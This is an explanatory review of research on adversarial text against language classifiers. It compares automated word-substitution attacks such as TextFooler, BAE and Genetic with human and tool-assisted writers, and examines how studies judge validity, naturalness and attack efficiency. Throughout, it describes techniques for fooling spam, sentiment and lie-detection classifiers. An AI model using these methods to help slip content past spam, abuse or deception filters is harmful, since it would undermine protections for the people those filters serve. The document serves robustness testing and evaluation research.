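# How people write adversarial text against language classifiers, with and without automated help

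## Text classifiers, adversarial text and the part people play

Adversarial text is text that someone has written or edited to make a computer program put it in the wrong category, although human readers still understand it correctly. A spammer who rewords an advertisement until it gets past an email filter is writing adversarial text. Much of the research since 2018 concerns programs that reword text automatically. In a smaller group of experiments, people reword the text, alone or with a program's help, and researchers measure how often they succeed and what the help contributes.

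### What a classifier returns

Adversarial text targets a text classifier, a model that gives a text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Many experiments use film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", which almost anyone can check. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) used a review that opens "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". Their classifier labelled it "negative" with 78.0% confidence.

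The model gives each label a score, with all the scores adding up to 100%, and chooses the label with the highest score. Confidence is the score of the chosen label, so 78.0% for "negative" leaves 22.0% for "positive". It does not measure how bad the reviewer thought the film was. With two labels, the answer switches at 50%, so a small change can matter more than a large one. A fall in the winning label's score from 55% to 45% changes the answer, while a fall from 90% to 60% does not (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*).

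The target classifier is the model that an attacker tries to make mislabel text. In most of this literature, it is small by current standards. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) used RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on film reviews until it labelled 93.8% of unseen reviews correctly. Newer work also attacks large general-purpose models that classify text on request. The targets in *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), for example, were GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Success rates from 2019 to 2022 were therefore measured on an older kind of target and may not carry over to these models.

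Attackers also differ in what they can see of the model. With white-box access, they can inspect its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. With black-box access, they can only send in texts, called queries, and read what comes back. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, describe a black-box attacker who knows nothing of the architecture, parameters or training data, and who receives a label and a confidence score for each query. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, add that a more realistic system might return only the label, so the attacker would not know how close a failed attempt came to changing it.

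### Why text differs from images

Research on adversarial examples began with images. In the standard illustration, which Xu and colleagues retell, someone adds faint noise to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier then labels it a gibbon with high confidence. An adversarial example is an input that the target classifier mislabels but that human readers or viewers would still label correctly. The altered photograph meets the second condition automatically because the noise is too faint for people to see.

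Readers can see every replaced word in a text, and Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that the idea of an indistinguishable change has no clear counterpart there. An attacker can still keep the meaning and the natural wording. Alzantot and colleagues' program changed "terrible" to "horrific" twice and to "horrifying" once in a film review, then replaced two milder words, one of them "kids", which became "youngsters". The classifier then classified the review as positive with 59.8% confidence, although the review's verdict on the film was the same.

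Natural wording matters because readers are more likely to look closely at an odd text. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) defines a text as less natural the more it makes readers suspect that someone has altered it. Preserving the meaning is a more basic requirement, because the easiest way to change a classifier's answer is to change what the text says. Xu and colleagues note that an attack could replace "amazing" with "awful", and Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, describe an attacker who changes "she" to "he" to mislead a model that identifies gender. In both cases the attack is not valid, because the new label is correct for the new text.

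Attacks on text also differ technically from attacks on images. A pixel can become very slightly brighter, so an attacker with white-box access can calculate how to nudge every pixel at once. A language model represents each whole word internally as a list of numbers, but a nudge to that list usually doesn't produce the list for another real word. Attackers therefore have to try actual words and see how the classifier responds.

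Edits that ignore the model's response achieve little. In *Evasion Attacks*, a small teaching study, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) tested attacks on both images and text. Calculated noise of medium strength cut the accuracy of a handwritten-digit classifier from 98.63% to 32.47%. For the text attacks, they took a few spam messages, swapped some characters ("netw0rk"), added stray spaces and appended a friendly closing phrase. None of the messages changed from "spam" to "not spam". They computed the image noise from the model's own parameters but fixed the text edits in advance, so the comparison does not isolate the difference between images and text, which is how they explain the results.

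### How an automated attack swaps words

A typical automated attack on text replaces single words and uses the classifier's responses to choose them. TextFooler, a program by Jin and colleagues, first deletes each word of the review in turn, queries the classifier, and ranks the words by how much their deletion lowers confidence in the correct label. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it looks up as many as 50 words of similar meaning and drops those that are a different part of speech or that, by an automatic measure, change the meaning of the sentence too much. It then tries each remaining word in the text, using one query per word. If one of them flips the label, the attack ends. If none does, TextFooler keeps the replacement that lowered the confidence most and moves on to the next word. Against BERT, a language model comparable to RoBERTa, this took 166 queries on average for film-review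 sentences of about 20 words, and 1,134 for full reviews of about 215.

*TextAttack* (2020) introduced a software library that several later studies use. The paper breaks every attack in this family into the same four parts: a goal, a set of constraints on the edited text, a way to generate changes and a way to search among them. The five attacks that recur in studies with human writers differ mainly in the last two parts.

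- TextFooler replaces the most influential words first, with near-synonyms that it finds by comparing numerical representations of words.
- BAE, from Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, blanks out a word and has a language model fill the gap with something that fits the context.
- PWWS takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary and, as Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, describe, orders the swaps by the word's influence combined with the effect of its replacement.
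- Genetic, the attack of Alzantot and colleagues, keeps a population of edited versions, recombines the more promising ones and mutates them over several generations.
- SememePSO, by Zang and colleagues, exchanges words that share the same basic units of meaning, and finds a working combination with a search method modelled on flocks of birds.

Researchers still build attacks of this type. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a genetic attack that, in its best case, cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%. BAE cut it only to 27.6%, but the genetic attack changed nearly twice as many words as BAE did.

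### Why researchers brought people in

A program of this sort can send a thousand queries, but it has only crude measures of whether the result still makes sense. Morris and colleagues found that 38% of the edits made by TextFooler and Genetic introduced grammatical errors. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) assembled the test set in *Adversarial GLUE* from 14 attack methods and had people check the texts. Around 90% of the automated examples had either changed the meaning or misled the human annotators as well. The standard was strict, as at least four of five annotators had to agree on the original label. Alzantot and colleagues used a looser measure, counting each reader's answer separately, and found that 92.3% of answers matched the original sentiment of their examples. Damage to the text is common, but its extent depends a good deal on the attack and the standard used to judge it.

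*Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) includes an example of a flawed automated attack on a film review. The reviewer complains that the director's guidelines for the actors were cleverer and better written than the film, and ends with "that's a bad sign". The target classifier, a BERT model, labelled the text negative with 97% confidence. After BAE replaced "bad" with "good", the classifier labelled it positive with 95% confidence. This is a success by the program's own test, but to a human reader the sentence now either praises the film or makes no sense.

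Garg and Ramakrishnan had foreseen the problem. They point out that a language model asked to fill in the last word of "the food was good" may well propose "bad", because it fits the grammar and the context perfectly. They therefore use an automatic score to discard candidates that make the whole sentence too dissimilar from the original. The swap in You and Lowd's example passed this check, probably because changing one word among more than thirty hardly affects such a score.

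Any fluent speaker would have rejected "good" immediately, but might not have guessed that the label depended on that one word. As You and Lowd put it, "Humans have excellent intuition about language, but weak intuition about deep networks". They add that automated attacks are often the opposite. People also cannot search by brute force. In the experiment by Mozes and colleagues, participants needed 10.9 queries on average to flip a label, while some of the programs needed thousands, so people are not simply doing the same search more slowly.

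This makes a case for combining the two, with the program finding the weak spot and the person choosing the words. But this hypothesis assumes that people trying to fool a classifier will still preserve the meaning of the text and will make good use of the program's output. Both assumptions need to be tested.

### How much help a writer can get

At one extreme, the writer gets no help and works from a general idea of what confuses a classifier. CheckList, one of the human-made sources in Wang and colleagues' test set, comes close to this. Its users list abilities that a language model should have, such as handling negation, and write sentence templates to test each one.

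More often the writer sees the label and the confidence after every attempt. An attack by a person who sees no more than this is a manual attack. Pfründer and colleagues asked people to rewrite a true statement so that it would look false to a lie-detecting classifier, or a false one so that it would look true. Each participant could make up to ten versions and saw the label and confidence for the original and every version so far. A language model, Llama 3.3, did the same task with the same feedback. Because participants needed to understand the feedback, one of the three attention checks asked what the label and the confidence mean. The researchers excluded 37 of 330 participants for getting two or more checks wrong.

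The lightest form of assistance is saliency, a score for how much a single word influences the classifier's output. The web page that Mozes and colleagues built coloured the influential words in each film review. This shows the writer where to make a change but not what to write. An automated attack can suggest what to write by proposing replacements, called candidate words. In the interface by You and Lowd, a mode called Select lets the writer open drop-down lists for up to five key words, pick a replacement or type a different one, and see the new label and confidence immediately.

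Mozes and colleagues describe their set-up as black-box, while You and Lowd call saliencies and candidate words "gray-box" help, but the two differ mostly in name. Both interfaces get their scores by deleting or replacing words and querying the classifier again, without using the model's internals. The writer gets the results of many queries that a program has already made.

The most extensive form of automated help is suggested text, where a program offers whole phrases or passages for the writer to accept or rework. In *A Framework Supporting Human-AI Adversarial Authorship*, Packer (2023) used an early tool of a similar kind, AuthorCAAT, to help writers conceal their identity from classifiers that recognise authors by their style. Its methods of changing a text include translating it into other languages. Language models have since made this sort of help available to anyone. *Effective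 faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) notes that, in principle, everyone can now instruct a model to rewrite a statement so that it misleads a lie-detection classifier or another person.

### What such studies are for

The most direct use is to test filters against spam, abuse and misinformation. You and Lowd argue that a fixed set of test texts is not enough, because a filter's real opponents keep looking for weaknesses. Those opponents already combine human and automated work. For example, spammers use "text spinners", programs that reword one message in many ways. An experiment with assisted writers is closer to that situation than one with a program alone. Carefully checked examples can also reveal weaknesses that an ordinary test score does not show. ELECTRA, a language model from 2020, averaged 93.16 on the usual version of a language-understanding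 benchmark but 41.69 on Wang and colleagues' adversarial version.

The other use is to produce training data. For ANLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, people wrote sentences to fool the current model, researchers trained a stronger model on those sentences, and the writers then attacked that one. Wang and colleagues argue that writers tend to put in minimal effort and take shortcuts, so examples collected by hand may cover less of the language than one would like.

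Automated attacks produce examples with far less human effort, but training on them has had mixed results. Ren and colleagues report that it made their classifiers more robust. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial examples to their training set and saw no improvement against new attacks. Invalid examples may be part of the reason. If the review with the "good sign" went into a training set under its old label, the classifier would learn that praise is negative. Morris and colleagues found that training on TextFooler's examples lowered a model's accuracy, but training on examples from a stricter version of the attack, which preserved meaning and grammar better, did not.

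## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

An automated attack stops as soon as the target classifier's output changes, and many papers count every such change as a success. Morris and colleagues proposed a stricter definition. A successful adversarial example fools the classifier and meets up to four constraints: it keeps the meaning of the original, adds no grammatical errors, stays close to the original spelling, and does not make readers suspect that someone has altered it. They illustrate these with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Writing "winter's" changes the meaning, and writing "compares" breaks the grammar. A version full of stray letters and digits ("5umm3r's") departs too far from the original spelling. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but "gonna" may make a reader suspect that someone has altered the line.

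The constraints on an adversarial text depend on the attacker's purpose. A plagiarised essay has to be grammatical, whereas people who download an illegal copy of a document know that someone has tampered with it and don't mind as long as the meaning survives. Overlap in spelling with the original is easy to compute, but it matters little when writers may rephrase freely.

Xu and colleagues also require that the original label is still correct. An edit that keeps the meaning usually keeps the label correct, but not always. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into modern and early modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" in a modern passage keeps its meaning but makes its label wrong. Conversely, changing a positive film review to praise the music instead of the actors alters its meaning but leaves its label correct. Evaluators therefore need separate questions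 for meaning and label.

### Whether the label is still correct

Xu and colleagues argue that only people can judge this. The usual method is to show the finished text to people who have not seen the original and ask them to label it. In the largest survey of this kind, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy ran nine word-level attacks against small classifiers trained on film and business reviews, and questioned 378 adults. Each participant labelled five altered texts and five unrelated originals, mixed together and shown one at a time. Participants correctly labelled 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals.

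Readers evidently mislabel about one in nine of the original reviews, so 71.86% is not the share of altered texts that are valid. Assuming that readers label valid altered texts as accurately as originals, about 56% of the altered texts are valid if all the others are so ambiguous that readers guess. About 78% are valid if all the others have clearly switched sentiment.

The results differ greatly between attacks. In the table, FGA is a faster version of Genetic, and PSO is SememePSO. Participants rated whether a text kept the original meaning on a scale from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

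| Text | Correct label (%) | Judged computer-altered (%) | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5 | 68.5 | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2 | 46.5 | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 63.9 | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5 | 59.1 | 2.58 |
| Originals | 88.78 | 21.43 | – |

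An attack can do well on one criterion because it does badly on another. BAE, which picks words to fit the context, aroused less suspicion than any other attack except FGA, but readers' labels for its texts were little more accurate than chance.

### Whether the meaning is the same

Human ratings of whether an attack preserves a text's meaning depend heavily on how researchers word the question. Jin and colleagues asked judges whether each TextFooler sentence was similar to the original, ambiguous or dissimilar, and scored the answers 1, 0.5 and 0. The average for film reviews was 0.91. Morris and colleagues showed raters both texts with the differences highlighted and asked how far they agreed that the changes "preserve the original meaning". On a scale from 1 to 5, TextFooler averaged 3.28 and Genetic 2.70, both well below the pass mark of 4 ("agree") that the researchers had set. They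 think people call two sentences similar when most of the words match, even if one word reverses the meaning. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies attacked different classifiers, so the wording may not account for all of the difference in ratings.

A narrower test judges only the changed word. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had raters judge 100 replacements per attack as bare word pairs and another 100 with a little of the surrounding text. On a seven-point scale, PWWS scored 3.83 for bare pairs and 2.70 in context. Its dictionary synonyms look reasonable in isolation but often match the wrong sense of the word. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that of the 26,600 words PWWS replaced in news texts, 20.2% received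 a synonym in the right sense and 75.4% a synonym of some other sense, as if "I highly recommend it" had become "I highly urge it".

Rating single words catches changes that a reader of the whole text skims over, but it can be very strict. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every replacement in it is rated at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). If a share *q* of replacements passes, then roughly *q* to the power *i* of texts with *i* changed words pass. About 24% of TextFooler's replacements passed in context, so under 6% of texts with two changes would pass, and about 1.4% of texts with three. From the number of words each attack usually changes, Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid, and about 1% of BAE's. The calculation treats the replacements as independent, which they are not, but Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimates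 too high.

About 4% of TextFooler's texts are valid by the word-by-word standard, while the readers in Dyrmishi's survey labelled 85.9% of them correctly. The texts and classifiers were not the same, but most of the gap surely comes from the difference between the two standards. A text can fail the word-by-word standard because of one loose synonym that few readers would mind, whereas readers can correctly label a review with garbled details as long as it still sounds negative.

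Programs usually use a similarity score to estimate whether an altered text keeps the original's meaning. The score compares numerical representations of the two texts. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with their opposites, it fell about as slowly as it did with synonyms. Even replacing words with randomly chosen common ones left it at roughly 0.80 or higher, while attacks often set the minimum acceptable score at about 0.85 or lower. Hauser and colleagues did find that replacements with higher scores were more likely to satisfy human raters. The score can therefore help filter out the worst texts, but a high score doesn't establish that the meaning is preserved.

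Morris and colleagues used human ratings to decide how strict the limits on an attack should be. They raised TextFooler's minimum similarity for a replaced word from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum for sentences at 0.98 and added a grammar check. Its success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on one set of film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on business reviews. Most of the original success had depended on lax limits, but Hauser and colleagues point out that limits this strict also reject some replacements that people find acceptable.

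### Grammar checkers and human raters

The standard tool for checking grammar is LanguageTool, a free checker with thousands of hand-written rules. Since the original texts contain mistakes too, the useful figure is how many errors the attack adds. Morris and colleagues found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of Genetic's. The checker is good at catching mistakes that people rarely make, such as putting a singular article before a plural noun ("a grates"), which appeared 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered texts.

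The grammar checker LanguageTool often misses wrong verb forms. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which it had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported only 0.97 errors per text. This is a particular problem when an attack uses the checker as a filter, because any errors left in the texts that pass are ones the checker missed. Morris and colleagues report 0% grammatical errors for their stricter attack, but Chiang and Lee found that its texts often contained wrong verb forms. A fair assessment needs a method of checking grammar that the attack did not use.

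Other automatic measures have failed too. Xu and colleagues found that a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences rated strings of jumbled words as very acceptable.

Human raters notice more errors than automated grammar checkers do. In Dyrmishi's survey, people who saw both versions said the attack had introduced errors in 40.6% of texts, while LanguageTool reported errors in only 17.7%. But participants with better English reported more added errors, so grammar ratings depend on who the raters are.

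The wording of a question can also lead to mistakes in analyzing the answers. When participants saw a text on its own, BERT-Attack had the lowest reported error rate of the nine attacks (23.7%) and CLARE the highest (53.8%). When they also saw the original, BERT-Attack had the highest (55.4%) and CLARE the lowest (16.4%). Dyrmishi and colleagues infer that people judge grammar very differently once they can compare texts. A simpler explanation may be that the analysis counted "yes" as an error for single texts, although the question was whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If so, correcting the mistake would make the two sets of results largely agree.

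### Naturalness and suspicion

Naturalness is the broadest criterion, and Dyrmishi and colleagues include grammar and clarity in it. The most direct test is to ask readers whether a person wrote the text as it stands or a computer altered it. Morris and colleagues asked raters this about 100 film-review sentences and their TextFooler versions, collecting ten answers for each text. Raters were right 69.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They thought a computer had altered 57% of the TextFooler versions and 18.6% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues found similar rates across nine attacks, 60.33% for altered texts and 21.43% for originals. Both rates are needed because people told to watch for alterations also suspect about a fifth of untouched texts.

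Unclear meaning seems to make readers much more likely to suspect that a text has been altered. In Dyrmishi's survey, participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated least clear and 25.5% of those they rated clearest. When asked to pick out the altered words in the texts they suspected, they found 45.28% of those words.

*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2024) measured suspicion on a five-point scale, because a yes-or-no answer does not distinguish faint doubt from certainty. Readers rated about 3,000 film-review sentences from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Some sentences were original, and others had been altered by TextFooler, Genetic, BAE or an attack that adds typing errors. Originals averaged 2.05 and altered sentences 2.42, with BAE's sentences averaging the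 highest at 2.68.

The difference is small, and if the scale is converted back to a yes or no, the result depends heavily on the cut-off. Raters suspected 27% of the altered sentences if only ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, and 71% if everything above 1 counts. Tonni and colleagues note that the second figure is closer to Dyrmishi's 60.33%, but with that cut-off raters also suspected 61% of the originals. With either cut-off, the gap between altered and original sentences is 10 points, compared with almost 40 in Dyrmishi's survey. One possible reason is that Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included many heavily altered texts, some with up to 40% of the words changed.

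Of 315 sentences that three people rated, only 43 received the same suspicion score from all three. When Tonni and colleagues told a new group of raters that most of the sentences were altered, the average for originals rose to 2.42, the same average that altered sentences had received without the hint. Suspicion scores are therefore hard to compare between studies that gave raters different instructions. A program's similarity score cannot replace human ratings either, because eleven such measures had almost no correlation with suspicion.

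In all these tests, raters saw one version of a text at a time. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, showed raters the original and the altered text together, with the changed words in colour, and asked them to rate the pair from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). TextFooler's versions averaged 2.94 for film reviews and 2.82 for Trustpilot customer reviews. The Trustpilot classifier predicted the reviewer's gender. Readers could not have confirmed that label, so comparing the text with the original was a more sensible test.

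This format helps identify which changes bother people. Changed names stood out, as when "the us and china" became "the us and porcelain", and reviews with such changes averaged 3.12. Words in the wrong grammatical form and foreign words made no clear difference, although only 22 reviews contained a foreign word. The researchers then blocked all three kinds of change and re-attacked the 449 worst-rated reviews. The new version did better in 247 cases, and substituting these improved the overall average from 2.82 to 2.54. Some of that gain is probably chance, because ratings this variable tend to improve when only the worst texts are re-rated, and the researchers kept the old version wherever the new one was no better.

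### Writers' claims and independent raters

A person has to judge the text that an automated attack produces. Human writers can judge their own text, but they know what they meant to say and often earn a bonus for succeeding. In *Challenge AI Mind* (2018), people made up sentences to fool a program that detects sentiment and clicked "I win" when they thought they had succeeded. At least five other workers then checked that the sentence was English and made sense, and labelled its sentiment. The writer's bonus depended on these workers' verdict, which gave writers a reason to be careful.

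*Adversarial NLI* (2019), the paper that introduced the ANLI dataset, reports two error rates. The unverified rate counts every text on which the model disagreed with the writer's intended label, while the verified rate includes only those where other people confirmed that label. In the first round of writing, about one text in five was a verified error.

One independent rater is not enough to confirm that an attack succeeded, because raters can disagree. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) had three people check each question written to defeat a question-answering model. Their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Independent checks also miss successes that nobody submits. In *Challenge AI Mind*, the checkers saw only the sentences for which the writer had claimed a win, so a real success could go unchecked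 if the writer misread the sentence's sentiment.

### Measuring difficulty

How hard an attack was is a separate matter from whether it worked. There are four common measures.

- **Minutes per success** is the total working time, including time spent on failures, divided by the number of successes.
- **Queries** include both those the writer makes and those a program makes.
- **Tries** are the versions of a text that the writer submits before one works or the writer stops.
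- **Self-rated effort** is the writer's own answer, usually on a short scale, to a question about how hard the task was.

The number of tries and the time per verified error sometimes rise together, as they did in the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, when the models became harder to fool. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), in which people wrote questions about pictures, gives about five tries and four minutes per success.

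Different measures of difficulty can give conflicting results. When Morris and colleagues tightened the limits on TextFooler, its success rate on film-review sentences fell from 91.1% to 10.6%, which suggests a harder task. But the average number of queries also fell, from 77.0 to 27.1, probably because the program had fewer permitted words to test. Query counts can also differ from the number of tries when a writer uses a tool, because the tool may query the classifier hundreds of times to prepare its suggestions while the writer submits three versions. Self-rated effort can mislead too, because a writer who doesn't notice that the meaning has changed will find the task easy.

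Which group of writers is faster can depend on whether time is measured per question or per validated success. Bartolo and colleagues compared writers who simply composed questions with writers who also tried to beat the model. Neither group had a suggestion tool. The first group was slightly faster per question, with a median of 57.2 seconds against 61.5. But only 0.63% of the first group's questions were validated successes, against 1.86% of the second's. The first group needed about 3.2 hours per validated success, and the second about 1.4.

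### Combining success, validity and time

Two formulas bring these measures together. Let *p* be the attack success rate, the share of attempted texts on which the classifier's label changes to the wrong one. Let *v* be the share of those successes that independent raters accept as valid. Then

valid success rate = *p* × *v*

If an attempt takes *m* minutes on average, 100 attempts take 100*m* minutes and produce 100 × *p* × *v* valid examples. Dividing one by the other gives

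time per valid example = *m* / (*p* × *v*)

An attempt here means all the work on one text, however many tries it takes and whether or not it succeeds. The average must be the mean, because the median barely reflects the few attempts that take very long. For example, dividing the median of 57.2 seconds in Bartolo's first group by 0.63% gives about 2.5 hours instead of the reported 3.2. Replacing minutes with queries in the second formula gives the number of queries per valid example.

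In the following invented example, two attacks each attempt 100 texts. Raters accept 30% of attack A's successes and 80% of attack B's.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which the label changes | 90 | 50 |
| Valid examples | 27 | 40 |
| Mean minutes per attempt | 3 | 4 |
| Minutes per success | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| Minutes per valid example | 11.1 | 10.0 |

Attack A has nearly twice the raw success rate and seems more than twice as fast, but it produces fewer valid examples and takes longer to produce each one. The ranking depends on *v*. If raters accepted more than a third of A's successes, A would produce valid examples faster, and if they accepted more than 44%, it would also produce more of them from the same 100 texts.

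Published results contain a similar reversal. On business reviews, Hauser and colleagues measured a raw success rate of 93.47% for BERT-Attack and 90.47% for TextFooler. Multiplying these by their validity estimates, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 4% for TextFooler, gives valid success rates of below 1.9% and about 3.6%. With the shares of correct labels from Dyrmishi's survey instead, TextFooler would still lead, but with about 78% to BERT-Attack's 66%. A valid success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also states what it asked the raters.

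## Comparing people with automated attacks on the same texts

A comparison between people and automated attacks is fair only if both edit the same texts to fool the same classifier and the same raters judge the results. Mozes and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind in 2021, when they asked people to fool a good classifier by replacing single words without changing what a text says. Automated attacks had mostly failed at this under stricter limits, so it was unclear whether anyone could do it.

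### What the writers had to do

Mozes and colleagues used Amazon's Mechanical Turk to recruit 43 crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online. All were in Canada, the US or the UK and had a good record on more than 1,000 earlier jobs. They worked through four tasks with four texts each.

1. They wrote a film review with a given sentiment. The classifier recognised the intended sentiment in 90% of these reviews.
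2. They wrote a review that the classifier would mislabel, and succeeded 80% of the time.
3. They replaced words in an existing review until the label changed, without having to preserve its meaning or grammar. They succeeded 86% of the time.
4. They did the same with another four reviews, but now had to preserve both. The success rate fell to 49%.

The first three tasks were practice, and only the fourth counts in the comparison with automated attacks. After two submissions were lost to technical errors, 170 reviews remained.

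In the third and fourth tasks, writers could replace single words but not add or delete any, as with most of the programs. After each round of changes, the page showed the classifier's new label and confidence. It also coloured every word by its saliency, which Mozes and colleagues measured by replacing the word with one unknown to the classifier and recording the change in confidence. Writers could undo changes and switch the colours off. They had to submit at least 15 rounds before moving on to the next review, and the reviews were ordered from shortest to longest.

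The third and fourth tasks differ only in their rules, so most of the drop from 86% to 49% probably comes from having to preserve meaning and grammar. Everyone did the strict task last, so fatigue may have added to the drop, although they had also had more practice by then. Even without the rules, writers failed on about one review in seven. They could turn a complaint into praise, but doing that one word at a time in a long review is laborious.

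Mozes and colleagues also gave the strict task to academic researchers with experience in language processing, who changed the label less often than the crowdworkers did. The paper doesn't report how much less often or include ratings of the experts' texts, so it is unclear whether they were worse at the task or followed the rules more strictly. For example, if the experts had changed the label on 35% of reviews and kept the sentiment in 81% of those, they would have produced as many valid examples per review as the crowdworkers.

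Four automated attacks then edited the same 170 reviews to fool the same classifier: TextFooler, BAE, SememePSO and a faster version of Genetic. All used their default settings in the TextAttack library.

For each edited review, the raters saw the first version that changed the label or, if none did, the version that came closest. One group of 120 people rated sentiment from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and another 120 rated naturalness on a similar scale. Each text received 3.55 ratings on average. Mozes and colleagues counted a mean sentiment above 3 as positive and below 3 as negative. On the unedited reviews, these ratings correlated closely with the original labels (0.89).

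### One review, edited five ways

One reviewer recommends a film to people who have trouble sleeping, wonders how big stars ended up in "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen", and ends by saying they are going back to their nap. The table shows the changes made to "dullest" and to the rest of the review.

| Version | "dullest" became | Other words changed | Classifier's label | Naturalness (1–5) | Sentiment (1–5) |
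|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | negative | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Crowdworker | simplest | 6, including "neat" to "clever" | positive | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Genetic | dullest (no change) | 14, including "pop" to "dad" | negative | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| BAE | liest | none | positive | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| TextFooler | neatest | none | positive | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| SememePSO | deepest | none | positive | 4.3 | 1.0 |

Three of the programs changed the label by replacing the same single word. The crowdworker replaced that word and six others, including "boggles", which became "amazes". Most of the replacements are reasonable synonyms, and "simplest" is still mild criticism, but "neatest" turns the insult into a compliment and "liest" is not a word. Raters still judged all three programs' versions completely negative, because the rest of the review describes the film as a cure for insomnia. Genetic made the most changes,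 including one that produced the nonsensical instruction to "dad in this movie", and failed to change the label.

### Success before and after the sentiment check

In this example, the crowdworker's edit is arguably the most faithful of those that worked, but the results for all 170 reviews look quite different. In the next table, the first three columns of figures come from Mozes and colleagues. The last column is the valid success rate, calculated for this report from the first two.

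| | Label changed (%) | Sentiment kept when label changed (%) | Mean shift in sentiment rating (points) | Valid success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8 | 58 | 1.15 | 28 |
| Genetic | 38.2 | 86 | 0.33 | 33 |
| BAE | 43.0 | 82 | 0.29 | 35 |
| SememePSO | 100.0 | 82 | 0.47 | 82 |
| TextFooler | 99.4 | 93 | 0.28 | 92 |

People changed the label more often than Genetic and BAE did, but produced slightly fewer valid examples, about 48 of 170 compared with 56 for Genetic and 60 for BAE. That difference could be due to chance, but the lead of SememePSO and TextFooler is far too large to be. Their lead is also unlikely to be specific to this classifier, because all four programs had similar success rates against a second RoBERTa model.

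In 42% of the cases where people changed the classifier's label, raters' judgments of the edited review matched the new label. The classifier was therefore correct, because the edits had turned a negative review positive or the reverse. When people failed to change the label, 90% of their texts kept the original sentiment. This suggests that many writers who did change the label did so by rewriting the opinion.

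The design of the task may have encouraged this. After every round, the page showed writers how much the confidence had changed, but not how much the meaning had. Writers were paid $12.40 per job, and the paper mentions no bonus for keeping the sentiment. The programs have only crude limits on how much the meaning can change, but they apply them to every swap. Mozes and colleagues did not test these explanations.

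Mozes and colleagues excluded from their analysis 80 texts with a mean sentiment rating of exactly 3, out of nearly 1,200 that the raters saw, and did not report how many came from each attack. One could count these texts as failures, since a reader who cannot tell whether a review is positive or negative has hardly confirmed its label. That would lower the valid success rates, and Genetic's would equal people's if about nine of the texts were Genetic's successes and none were people's. The main result would still hold. Even if all 80 came from a single attack, the valid success rate would still be about 49% for TextFooler or 43% for SememePSO.

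Later descriptions of the experiment do not always match these results. Pfründer and colleagues write that under validity constraints human edits "remained valid more often" than automated ones. In the sentiment ratings, however, people preserved the sentiment less often than any of the programs, whether or not the text's label changed. Among texts whose label stayed the same, people preserved it in 90%, against at least 97% for the programs. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, make a weaker claim, that under such constraints human examples "do not differ" from automated ones. For valid success, this is roughly true of comparisons with Genetic or BAE, but not with SememePSO or TextFooler.

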